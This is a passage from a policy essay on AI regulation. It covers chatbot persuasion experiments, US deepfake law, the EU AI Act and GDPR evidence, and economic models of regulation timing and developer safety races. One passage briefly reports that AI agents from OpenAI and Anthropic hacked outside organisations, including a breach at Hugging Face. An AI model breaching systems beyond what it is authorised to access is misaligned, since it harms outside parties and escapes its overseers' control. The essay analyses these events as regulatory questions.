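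Conversations with chatbots have shifted voters' preferences more than video ads have. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had Americans discuss the 2024 presidential race with a chatbot that argued for one candidate. The pro-Kamala Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of typical video ads in earlier races. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, similar chatbots moved opposing voters by around ten points.

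Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) then tested what makes a chatbot persuasive, in experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and telling it to fill its answers with facts and evidence also helped a lot. The same methods made its claims less accurate, so a campaign that optimised a chatbot for persuasion could spread falsehoods without intending to.

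These effects were measured in people who were paid to take part and had agreed to talk politics with a machine. A campaign would first have to get undecided voters into such a conversation, and few people volunteer for one. The technique can also correct false beliefs. In a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, talking to a chatbot reduced people's confidence in a conspiracy theory they held by an average of about 20% for at least two months. A rule against persuasive political chatbots would block both uses. Almost none of the state laws on election deepfakes would cover a chatbot that argues in text.

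Fabricated media may also do harm by making people doubt what is real. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested this in experiments with over 15,000 Americans, in which a politician caught in a real scandal dismissed the story as misinformation. The denial won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but generally not when they had watched it on video. If fakes become common enough that voters stop trusting video, such denials may work against video too. This loss of trust would build up slowly over many elections, and comparing vote shares in any one election would not reveal it.

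### What free-speech law leaves open

California passed two of the strictest laws on election deepfakes in September 2024, and a federal judge, John Mendez, struck down both within a year. One banned knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content about a candidate in the 120 days before an election, and let anyone who received such content sue. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, challenged the law the day the governor signed it. It exempted satire only if the satire carried a label as large as the largest text in the video, and Kohls said the label would have filled his whole screen.

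Because the law singled out speech for its content, the state had to show that it served a compelling interest and restricted no more speech than necessary. Mendez accepted that fair elections are a compelling interest. But the law also covered content merely likely to damage a candidate's reputation, and he thought that answering political falsehoods, the usual remedy, would restrict speech less. He called most of the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel". His reasoning draws on a 2012 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Alvarez*, which held that lies do not lose constitutional protection just because they are false.

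The other law required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes. It failed for a different reason, since Section 230, a federal statute, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Challenges to AI laws now often rely on free speech, as xAI's did against Colorado's 2024 act. Minnesota's deepfake law survived an early challenge, but the outcome did not settle whether the law is valid. The challenge failed because Kohls had labelled his videos as parody, which put them outside the law, and his fellow plaintiff had waited too long to sue.

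Legislators can still ban false information about when, where and how to vote, and the Supreme Court has indicated that such bans are allowed. A ban like this would cover the New Hampshire robocall but not a fake speech about taxes. Legislators can also ban impersonation used to commit fraud. A candidate can sue for defamation, but a public figure must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth, and the case will normally end long after the election.

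A requirement to put a short label on paid ads has a reasonable chance of surviving in court, because the Supreme Court has upheld requirements that ads name their sponsors. But a court could treat disclosing how an ad was made differently from disclosing who paid for it. A legislature would improve the requirement's chances by limiting it to realistic depictions of real people doing or saying things they did not, and by keeping the label small enough not to spoil a parody.

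Lawmakers have the most freedom to regulate intimate images. The highest courts of Illinois and Minnesota have upheld laws against sharing real ones without consent, because such laws protect privacy and do little to restrict public debate. The privacy argument is weaker for fakes, which reveal nothing true about the victim, but they cause similar humiliation and add nothing to politics. A law requiring companies to build reasonable safeguards into image generators would be less certain to survive in court, since companies could argue that it restricts a tool for lawful expression. The outcome may depend on how many legitimate images the safeguards also block, which xAI's competitors could measure today from their own systems' refusals.

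## Europe's early rules and what they cost

The European Union has gone further with advance rules on AI than any other large democracy, so if such rules seriously hold back innovation, the effect should be visible there. The AI Act became law in August 2024, but the EU has postponed its most burdensome duties until the end of 2027. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect and comes from an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has limited what companies may do with personal data since May 2018.

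### What the AI Act requires, and when

The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers by risk, as the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide, explains.

1. **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work or school, and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases.
2. **High risk.** This tier covers software for hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, and safety functions in infrastructure and products. Its makers will have to meet standards for data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. They must confirm before sale that they have done so, in many cases by assessing themselves.
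3. **Limited risk.** Companies must tell people when they are talking to a machine, and label deepfakes.
4. **Minimal risk.** Everything else, such as a spam filter, carries no new duties.

A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Their developers must document each model and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the main threshold in President Biden's order. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

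The first four rows of this table apply as of December 2026. The dates come from *AI Act* (2025), which the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models, at first without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes, and the Commission's power to enforce the duties on models |
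| 2 December 2026 | The ban on "nudification" tools, and machine-readable marks on the output of generators already on sale before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for hiring, credit and other listed uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

The last two dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs, because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up authorities. Standards matter because the law presumes that a company complies if it follows an official one. Without a standard, each company has to work out for itself how accurate its system needs to be.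 The Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and published the first one in October 2026. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported for the Chinese news outlet Yicai that by March 2026 only 8 of the 27 member states had named a contact point for enforcement, which was due the previous August.

Defenders of deregulation can fairly say that Europe wrote duties into law before anyone had worked out how to meet them. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the Omnibus only gave Brussels more time.

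The delay also affects safety. A company that lawfully puts a hiring product on sale before 2 December 2027 can keep selling that version without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. This gives companies 16 more months to release products under the old rules, and a reason not to improve them afterwards. Hospitals were slow to replace Epic's old sepsis model even without such an incentive.

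### Apps that disappeared from Google Play

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%, from roughly 200,000 to 100,000 a quarter.

The harm to users depends on how much they would have used the lost apps. The apps that left had accounted for about 3.3% of usage, so few people can have missed them. The new apps that were never released matter more, because developers can't tell in advance which ones will succeed. Before the GDPR, roughly a fifth of new apps reached 10,000 installations within a year. The number that did so fell by 43.7%, nearly as much as the total number of new apps. At 200,000 new apps a quarter, that is about 17,500 fewer moderately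 successful apps every three months.

Janßen and colleagues then modelled how readily people switch from one app to another. They estimated that if entry stayed that low, consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps. The main version of the model removes apps at random, as if no one could predict which would succeed, and leaves out the value of privacy, which the law was meant to protect. New apps did become somewhat less intrusive. The share requesting at least one sensitive permission, such as access to contacts or location, fell from about 50% to 44%, though part of that drop continued an earlier trend.

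The larger problem is that the study has no real comparison group, as Janßen and colleagues acknowledge. The GDPR protects people in the EU wherever the developer is, so they could not find developers it didn't affect. In the year after it took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with 37.7% to 50% of apps from six distant countries, including India and Japan. They take this as a sign that the law affected apps worldwide. But the figures would look much the same if something other than the GDPR had caused apps to disappear worldwide.

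Google may have been doing that. It announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical requirements, and it was removing apps that broke its privacy policies. Google Play lost more than 116,000 apps on a single day in late March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR applied. Apple's store did not lose anywhere near a third of its apps that year. Europe also brought in less than a fifth of Google Play's revenue, so a developer who feared the law could have left Europe and kept selling elsewhere.

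The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to other causes, because entry halved on Apple's store too. But entry began to fall on both stores before the law applied, and Apple had started rejecting template-built apps in 2017. More direct evidence comes from a survey of 650 German developers, also by Janßen and colleagues. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed. The survey missed developers who had given up altogether, and it counts developers rather than apps. Still, its results make it likely that the GDPR stopped many apps, though probably fewer than the headline figures suggest.

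### Venture investment and the use of data

Research on investment does have a comparison group. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares deals in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of any fixed differences between the two places. Suppose each starts with 100 deals a month, then the United States rises to 115 and Europe falls to 95. Europe now has 17% fewer deals than the United States, although its own total fell by only 5%.

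Their first version, which covered July 2017 to September 2018, found 17.6% fewer deals a week in the EU relative to the United States, and 39.6% less money in the average deal. The published version covers January 2014 to April 2019. According to a summary by its publisher, INFORMS (2021), monthly EU deals fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, by about 31% for ventures that depend heavily on data, and by 30.3% for ventures up to three years old. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results, so an American boom can't be the whole explanation. The timing is also consistent with the law having an effect. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* reports much smaller effects between the law's adoption in 2016 and its start in 2018.

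The figures may still overstate the loss. They cover less than a year under the law, and the effect was larger in the first six months than in the next six, so some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators behaved. The method also counts a deal twice if it moves from Europe to the United States. If each starts with 100 deals and 5 move, Europe has 95 and the United States has 105. Europe then appears 9.5% behind, although it lost only 5% of its deals.

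A stricter design gave a smaller estimate. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, compared industries that rely heavily on data with industries that do not, in Europe and in the United States. This comparison removes the effect of anything that hit all European start-ups at once, such as a change in interest rates. Funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% in Europe's data-reliant industries. An earlier version, by Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), found that American investors partly made up for this by joining rounds led by Europeans. The size of the overall loss is therefore uncertain, but all these designs found that investment fell, and they make a stronger case against early rules than the app study does.

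Established companies also cut back on data. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues used records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less processing than the American firms. The researchers estimated that the law had raised the cost of data by about 20% on average.

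The law was meant to cause some of this reduction. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) compares 294 publishers' sites and estimates that the law reduced trackers by about 1.7 per site in one of its samples. Other losses are harder to interpret. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of the research, cites a 12% fall in page views and online sales recorded by Adobe's software. Part of that fall may come from people who still visited and bought things but refused tracking. After France's regulator fined Google in January 2019, visits from the EU fell a further 5.1% relative to visits from elsewhere, but *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) warns that this may only continue an existing trend.

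### Does the GDPR's record carry over to AI?

The GDPR raised app developers' costs. It also reduced their income, because just over two-thirds of app revenue came from advertising, which often relied on personal data. Only the higher costs carry over fully to the AI Act. A company that sells hiring software to employers, for example, doesn't lose revenue by documenting how the software works. The GDPR also applies to nearly every business with customers, whereas the AI Act places its heaviest duties on a limited list of uses and on a few rich model developers.

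Jia and colleagues suggest that investors held back after the GDPR partly because nobody knew what would count as compliance, and the AI Act has the same problem until its standards are ready. The GDPR evidence also applies to AI directly in one respect, since the law governs the personal data that companies use to train models and run chatbots. The GDPR has delayed more AI products than the AI Act has.

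### Products that arrived late

The best-documented delays date from 2023 to 2025.

| Product | Released elsewhere | Released in the EU | Delay | Law involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 16 weeks | Data protection |
| Meta AI assistant | April 2024 | March 2025 | 11 months | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Competition, according to Apple |
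| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | 12 weeks | OpenAI named no single law |
| Live translation on Apple's AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | 3 months | Competition, according to Apple |

The AI Act is unlikely to have caused any of these delays directly. Bard came out before the Act passed, and the duties on general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025. Companies may have held products back while they prepared for the Act, but they mostly gave other reasons.

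Ireland's data-protection regulator said in June 2023 that Google had not yet given it an assessment of Bard's privacy risks. Google had planned to launch Bard in the EU that week, so the regulator accounts for about a month of the EU's wait, and Google's own schedule accounts for the rest. Britain, which had kept almost the same data-protection law after leaving the EU, got Bard on the first day. How regulators apply a law can therefore matter as much as its wording.

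Apple blamed the delay in bringing Apple Intelligence to European iPhones on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to let rivals' products work with theirs. The Mac release supports that explanation, because the law's platform duties covered iPhones and iPads but not Macs, and Europeans could use Apple Intelligence on a Mac from October 2024. But the Mac version worked only in English at first. Apple added French, German, Italian and Spanish when it brought the iPhone version to Europe, so most Europeans would have waited for a version in their own language anyway. Apple also has an interest in blaming a law it wants changed.

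Sora reached Britain no sooner than the EU, although neither the AI Act nor the Digital Markets Act applies there.

Some products never became available in the EU. From September 2024, Meta's licences for Llama models that can read images excluded people and companies based there, though people could still use products that others had built with the models. This does more harm than a late phone feature, because start-ups can build on Llama for free, and European developers had to choose another model.

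Researchers have measured the effect of losing an AI product in one case. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries on GitHub, a site for sharing code. An early version of their study found that Italian output fell by about half for two working days, then recovered as many people got around the block. A later version, covering more than 36,000 GitHub users, found that experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. ChatGPT was worse at programming then than current models are now, so a four-week block would do much more damage today.

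### Estimates of what the AI Act costs

Most estimates of compliance costs go back to one study. In 2021 the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies calculated for the Commission that the high-risk duties would cost €29,277 a year for a system that cost €170,000 to develop, or about 17% of the development cost. The largest items were accuracy and robustness (€10,733) and human oversight (€7,764). A figure of about €29,300 still appears in the press, for example in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026). *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a Commission range of €23,850 to €40,400 per system.

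The Center for Data Innovation used the Commission's research to predict that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. The center is part of the think tank that estimated the cost of fifty state privacy laws at $1 trillion. CEPS researchers replied that the extra 17% cost applies only to high-risk systems, which they expected to be 5% to 15% of the total, and only to companies that were not already taking such precautions. If high-risk systems account for a tenth of AI spending, a 17% increase in their cost raises total AI spending by 1.7%.

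The average doesn't show how much more a company with few high-risk products would pay for each one. The 2021 study estimated that setting up a quality management system, a company-wide set of procedures for checking its products, would cost €193,000 to €330,000. At the lower figure, a company with one high-risk product would pay about €222,000 in the first year, including the €29,277, while a company with fifty would pay about €33,000 per product. The entrenchment argument is strong here, and the EU has partly accepted it. The Omnibus lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality system, which the original Act allowed only for the very smallest.

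All these numbers are forecasts. The 2021 study estimated the cost of a draft of the law, before ChatGPT existed, and no company has yet had to comply with the high-risk duties. Much of the real cost will depend on the missing standards.

### Other reasons for Europe's weakness

Bradford replies that Europe would lag behind the United States in technology even with looser rules. A European start-up has to deal with 27 systems of company law, tax and employment, and many languages. European households keep much of their savings in banks, and pension funds put little into venture capital. Until 2020, a German founder who went bankrupt might have to wait six years to be free of old debts. The United States has also drawn many of its technology founders from abroad, including Europe.

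The investment gap was already large before the GDPR, which supports her. According to *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021), venture capitalists invested about €6.5 billion in the EU in 2016 and €39.4 billion in the United States, six times as much. If the GDPR later cut European investment by 26%, the largest estimate for deals, the gap would have grown from sixfold to about eightfold, so most of it would have existed without the GDPR.

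Her argument has limits. Europe already had stricter privacy law than the United States in 2016, under a directive from 1995, so the earlier gap doesn't show what Europe would look like without early rules. Bankruptcy law and languages didn't change in May 2018, so they can't explain why deals fell then. Europe's other weaknesses may also make rules more damaging. A start-up in California that faces a €200,000 compliance bill can probably raise the money, while one in Lisbon may have to close. A government that can't quickly fix its capital markets therefore has more reason to keep compliance cheap.

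### Do European businesses use less AI?

European businesses do not seem to be far behind American ones in using AI. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20.0% of businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024 and 8.0% in 2023. The US Census Bureau's figure was about 18% at the end of 2025. But the American survey includes businesses with fewer than ten employees, which use AI less, and counts only use in the previous two weeks, so the United States may be ahead.

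In its 2025 survey, the European Investment Bank asked European and American companies the same questions. About 37% of the European companies and 36% of the American ones used generative AI, though the American companies tended to use it in more parts of the business. Europe's stricter rules have evidently not kept most willing companies from adopting AI. This only partly answers the defenders, because the survey counts a European company that uses an American chatbot as an adopter, and Europe still lacks a company that could have built that chatbot.

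Differences within the EU are much larger. In 2025, 42.0% of Danish businesses used AI, compared with 5.2% of Romanian ones, under the same AI Act and GDPR. Skills, income and the mix of industries must explain most of that gap. The rules could still be lowering adoption a little in every country, but that wouldn't show up in a comparison between member states.

Supporters of the Act also claim that clear rules encourage adoption, because a hospital or bank will buy AI more readily when it knows what the seller has checked. This is plausible, and companies that considered AI and decided against it often tell Eurostat that the legal consequences were unclear. But a new law can also create that uncertainty. Adoption in Europe has risen since 2023, but it rose in the United States too, so the increase doesn't settle whether clear rules help. Nobody can test the claim for high-risk systems until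 companies have standards to follow and buyers can see the results.

### What safety Europe has gained

The duties on high-risk systems have probably prevented little harm so far, because no company has had to obey them. They would have covered the hiring software and much of the medical AI that caused trouble in the United States. Some companies may have improved their products in preparation, but no one has measured this.

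Data-protection law has a better record. To get ChatGPT back into Italy, OpenAI explained how it used personal data, gave Europeans a form to object to the use of their data in training, and added an age check for Italian users. It also let users everywhere turn off their chat history. Four weeks without ChatGPT was a small loss compared with what these changes gained, though the age check relied on users to state their own age. The version of Meta AI that reached Europe in 2025 had not been trained on European users' posts.

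Transparency duties have begun to affect what companies do. According to 高, more than 180 organisations have signed an EU code on marking AI-generated content. OpenAI, one of the signatories, uses both a signed record of a file's origin and a hidden watermark, and has extended the system to audio. It began attaching such records to images in 2024, before it was required to, so the law is only partly responsible for these measures.

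The EU now has powers over frontier models that no American regulator has. Since August the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 24 August the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risks. Mätzler, who represents such developers, says the Office has moved from a cooperative approach to expecting the paperwork to be ready (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mills (2026) reports more than 30 recipients in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*.

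The Hugging Face breach happened a few weeks before these powers took effect. The duty to report serious incidents already applied in July, but the Commission could not yet enforce it. OpenAI had also signed a voluntary code, written to help developers comply with the Act, that calls for a report within five days of learning that a model was involved in a serious cyberattack. If the five days began when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, the report was due four days after the company told the public. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post.

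It is also unclear whether the Act covers the breach. The Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had not released. But the duties on models with systemic risk are meant to apply throughout a model's life, and OpenAI already sold other models in Europe. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identifies the exemption as the main legal question. If the Commission decides that the Act does not apply to a model under test, Europe's rules will, like California's, have failed to cover the breach, though for a different reason.

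## When it pays to regulate later

Governments can regulate AI too early or too late. Europe set duties for high-risk AI before it had standards for meeting them, while California's reporting duty mostly applies only after serious harm. Economists have studied when to regulate using models that consider little besides how likely a harm is, how people discover it and whether anyone can undo it.

### A two-period example

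Suppose a new AI product would provide public benefits worth 10 per period for two periods, with a 20% chance that it would also do damage worth 60 per period. A regulator can regulate later, by allowing its release now and withdrawing it if it proves harmful, or regulate in advance, by holding it back for one period of testing. Keeping it off the market permanently is worth 0.

1. **Release now, and withdrawal ends the harm.** In the first period the benefit is 10 and the expected damage is 20% of 60, or 12, so on average the product does 2 more harm than good. By the second period everyone knows whether it is harmful. It stays on sale only if it is harmless, which adds 80% of 10, or 8. The total is 10 − 12 + 8 = 6.
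2. **Hold it back, and testing reveals any harm.** Nobody gains or loses in the first period. In the second, the regulator releases the product only if it is harmless, so the total is 8.
3. **Hold it back, and testing reveals nothing.** The regulator knows no more than before. Release for the remaining period would be worth 10 − 12 = −2, so the product stays off the market and the total is 0.
4. **Release now, and the harm continues after withdrawal.** The first period is again worth −2. The second brings 8 in expected benefit but another 12 in expected damage, or −4. The total is −6.

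Regulating later is therefore the right choice if withdrawal ends the harm and no test would have found it (6 against 0). If a reliable test exists, holding the product back is better (8 against 6). If the harm continues after withdrawal, releasing the product now is the worst choice. Open-weight models are a hard case of this kind because their developers can't recall downloaded copies.

A real test will miss some harmful products. If it catches a share q of them and never rejects a harmless one, holding the product back is worth 10q − 2, or 0 if that is negative. Holding it back is worth more than a release the regulator can reverse only if the test catches more than 80% of harmful products.

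Even a perfect test isn't always worth waiting for. With a 10% chance of harm, releasing now is worth 10 − 6 + 9 = 13, and holding back is worth 9. Testing first is better only if the chance of harm exceeds 10/60, or one in six, because below that the product does more good than harm on average from the first day. RAND's calculation for driverless cars also depends on benefits that start late.

### Damage that nobody can undo

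In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) extend this reasoning to a whole economy. Each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may lead to a disaster, meaning it turns out to have many harmful uses. If so, some industries that have adopted it won't be able to switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become by then.

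Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that none is coming. In the paper's numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 quiet years the chance has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. The best policy is to let the least dangerous industries adopt the technology first and the others follow as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one.

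If the technology's growth rate is 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because it makes a disaster more damaging and a short delay less important, since more of the total benefit lies far in the future. This holds only when the damage would exceed what the technology produces. When the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

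Companies in this model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. A uniform tax would slow them down but wouldn't change which industries adopt it first. A social network might profit from AI that spreads disinformation, and so adopt it early, even though the damage to democracy would be large. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore see a case for barring the technology from the most dangerous uses until the risk has fallen, and compare this with the EU's list of high-risk uses.

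The weakest assumption is that society learns equally fast no matter how many people use the technology. They defend it by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before the technology is widely adopted. But Epic's sepsis model looked good in the company's own tests, and its problems became clear only when researchers examined its results in a hospital that used it. The figures of 40 and 60 years are also only as reliable as their inputs. They chose the 20% by taking the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts, about 10%, and doubling it to allow for lesser harms.

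### Harm that appears only in use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes the opposite, that people discover a harm only by using the product. If 30% of potential users adopt a harmful product in the first period, the regulator has a 30% chance of discovering the harm. If it does, withdrawing the product ends the harm.

Under these conditions, the value of learning is a reason to adopt faster. If b is the benefit per period, d the damage and δ the weight on the second period, releasing the product to everyone is worthwhile when the chance of harm is below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb). (Gans's draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but his own payoffs give a plus.) In the example above, where both periods count equally, the limit is 20/70, or about 29%. If the chance of harm is between 17% and 29%, the product does more harm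 than good on average at first, but the regulator should still allow it because of what everyone will learn.

The advice changes if people cannot stop using the product. Gans assumes that the benefits then continue as well as the damage, so releasing the example product to everyone is worth −4 rather than −6. If the chance of harm is only 15%, full release is worth 2, and holding the product back without learning anything is worth 1. Releasing it to about 57% of users first is better than either, at 3.4, because the regulator may discover the harm before everyone depends on the product.

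His main conclusion depends heavily on the regulator acting as soon as harm appears. Many hospitals kept Epic's old model for years after researchers had criticised it, and no regulator made them stop. Using a system also doesn't always reveal its harms. Pymetrics screened applicants for years before outside researchers measured the disparities at individual employers.

Gans's Project Syndicate commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommended small-scale experiments instead of a pause. That fits poorly with his formal model, in which people learn little from small trials. In the original example, a trial with 10% of users is worth −0.2 if it has only a 10% chance of revealing the harm. If it is certain to reveal it, the trial is worth 7.8, almost as much as a perfect laboratory test. Trials in a few hospitals could show that a sepsis alarm misses most patients, but small trials could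 not show what happens when every employer rejects the same applicants, because that harm exists only at scale.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) accounts for learning both from use and from the passage of time, so it weighs the danger of expanding too far against what is lost by delay. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) considers a regulator who doesn't know how a company learns about its product. The regulator can then best protect against a bad outcome by limiting use and adjusting the limit as evidence comes in. California's staged permits for driverless cars worked roughly this way.

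### Testing, liability and optimistic developers

Defenders of deregulation prefer liability to tests, and *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) works out when liability alone is enough. In the paper's model, a developer chooses how novel to make an algorithm. More novel algorithms have less predictable side effects, but in the model a trial on a very small group reveals those effects completely.

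If the developer must pay for all the harm, liability alone produces the right decisions. Suppose the developer of the example product can charge its users the full 10. It expects to pay 12 in damages if it releases the product untested, so it tests first. But a company can't pay more than it has. If damages cannot exceed its revenue of 10, it expects to pay only 20% of 10, or 2. It then expects a profit of 8 from a release that leaves society worse off by 2 on average.

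Compulsory testing solves most of this problem. Once a test shows that the product is harmful, the developer knows it would earn 10 and pay 10 in damages, so it would gain nothing by releasing it. Limited liability therefore works well enough when the harm is known, even though it is a poor deterrent to gambling on an untested product. Testing without liability would not be enough, because the developer might release a harmful product anyway. Also requiring official approval would prevent that, but developers would still build algorithms that were too risky, since they would bear little of the harm from the ones that passed.

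A later version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), reaches a different result. It assumes that developers are more optimistic than the public and that regulators can't observe what developers believe. Full liability then fails too, because a developer who sincerely puts the chance of harm at 5% expects to pay 3 and releases the product. The best policy is a compulsory trial for products whose risk is uncertain enough, after which regulators approve or withdraw them. The paper cites Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a sign that companies sometimes run such trials voluntarily.

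This version supports advance rules more strongly than the first, partly because of its assumptions. It judges every outcome by society's beliefs about the risk, which the regulator shares. If officials are too pessimistic and the developer is right, the same policy blocks a useful product. The new model also assumes the algorithm has already been designed, so it leaves out the excessive novelty that made approval inadequate in 2023. Both versions require someone to measure harm to the public during a trial, which the first version calls "an arduous task".

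Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, argues for tools that work after the fact, especially liability. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability suits a field where developers know much more than regulators, the two largely agree about the risk, and courts can trace the damage to its source. These conditions fit a faulty medical device better than a shared hiring algorithm.

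### Why rivals cut safety

Each of these models has either one developer or no rivalry over who finishes first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses its level of precautions, s, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest value of skill minus s finishes first, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

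A safe win is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams, with e and µ both equal to 1, start at complete safety, and neither knows its own skill or the other's. If one team cuts its precautions by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point, a gain of 0.01. The cut also adds one point to the risk of disaster if that team wins, which happens half the time, so the loss is 0.005. The gain exceeds the loss, so both teams make cuts. They stop at s = 0.5, where a win is worth half as much and the gain from a further cut only equals the loss. Neither team has improved its chance of winning, and the risk of disaster has risen from zero to 50%.

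Skill matters more when µ is larger, so there is less to gain from cutting precautions. The table shows the risk of disaster when µ is 2, calculated from their formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

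More teams mean more risk here, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less reason to worry about its own system's safety. There are exceptions when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill. Knowledge about skill is dangerous because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut precautions to stay ahead.

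In this model, a rule requiring full precautions from every team would help them all. The most skilled team wins whether all the teams cut precautions or all take full ones, so the rule would remove the risk of disaster without changing the winner. With two teams, full enmity and open information, the rule would raise each team's expected payoff before it learns its skill from 0.29 to 0.5.

A rule that binds only one team can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose one of two equally placed teams must take full precautions while the other takes half. The second team wins 72% of the time, and the risk of disaster is 36%. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its promise to pause. This is also the best theoretical argument against American rules that China would not share. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that regulation can sometimes stop a race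 to the bottom inside a country but is hard to apply across borders.

### What newer research adds

People in a laboratory race behave much as this theory predicts. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes one such game and repeats it with language models as players. A safe move advances a player by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5, but unsafe moves also raise the player's risk of a setback. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, and players don't know when it will end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people took more unsafe moves when they were behind, and that they responded to their opponent's last move. This supports the idea that a common rule could reduce risk-taking in a race. But a setback in the game hits only the player who took the risk, whereas a disaster in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model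 hits everyone.

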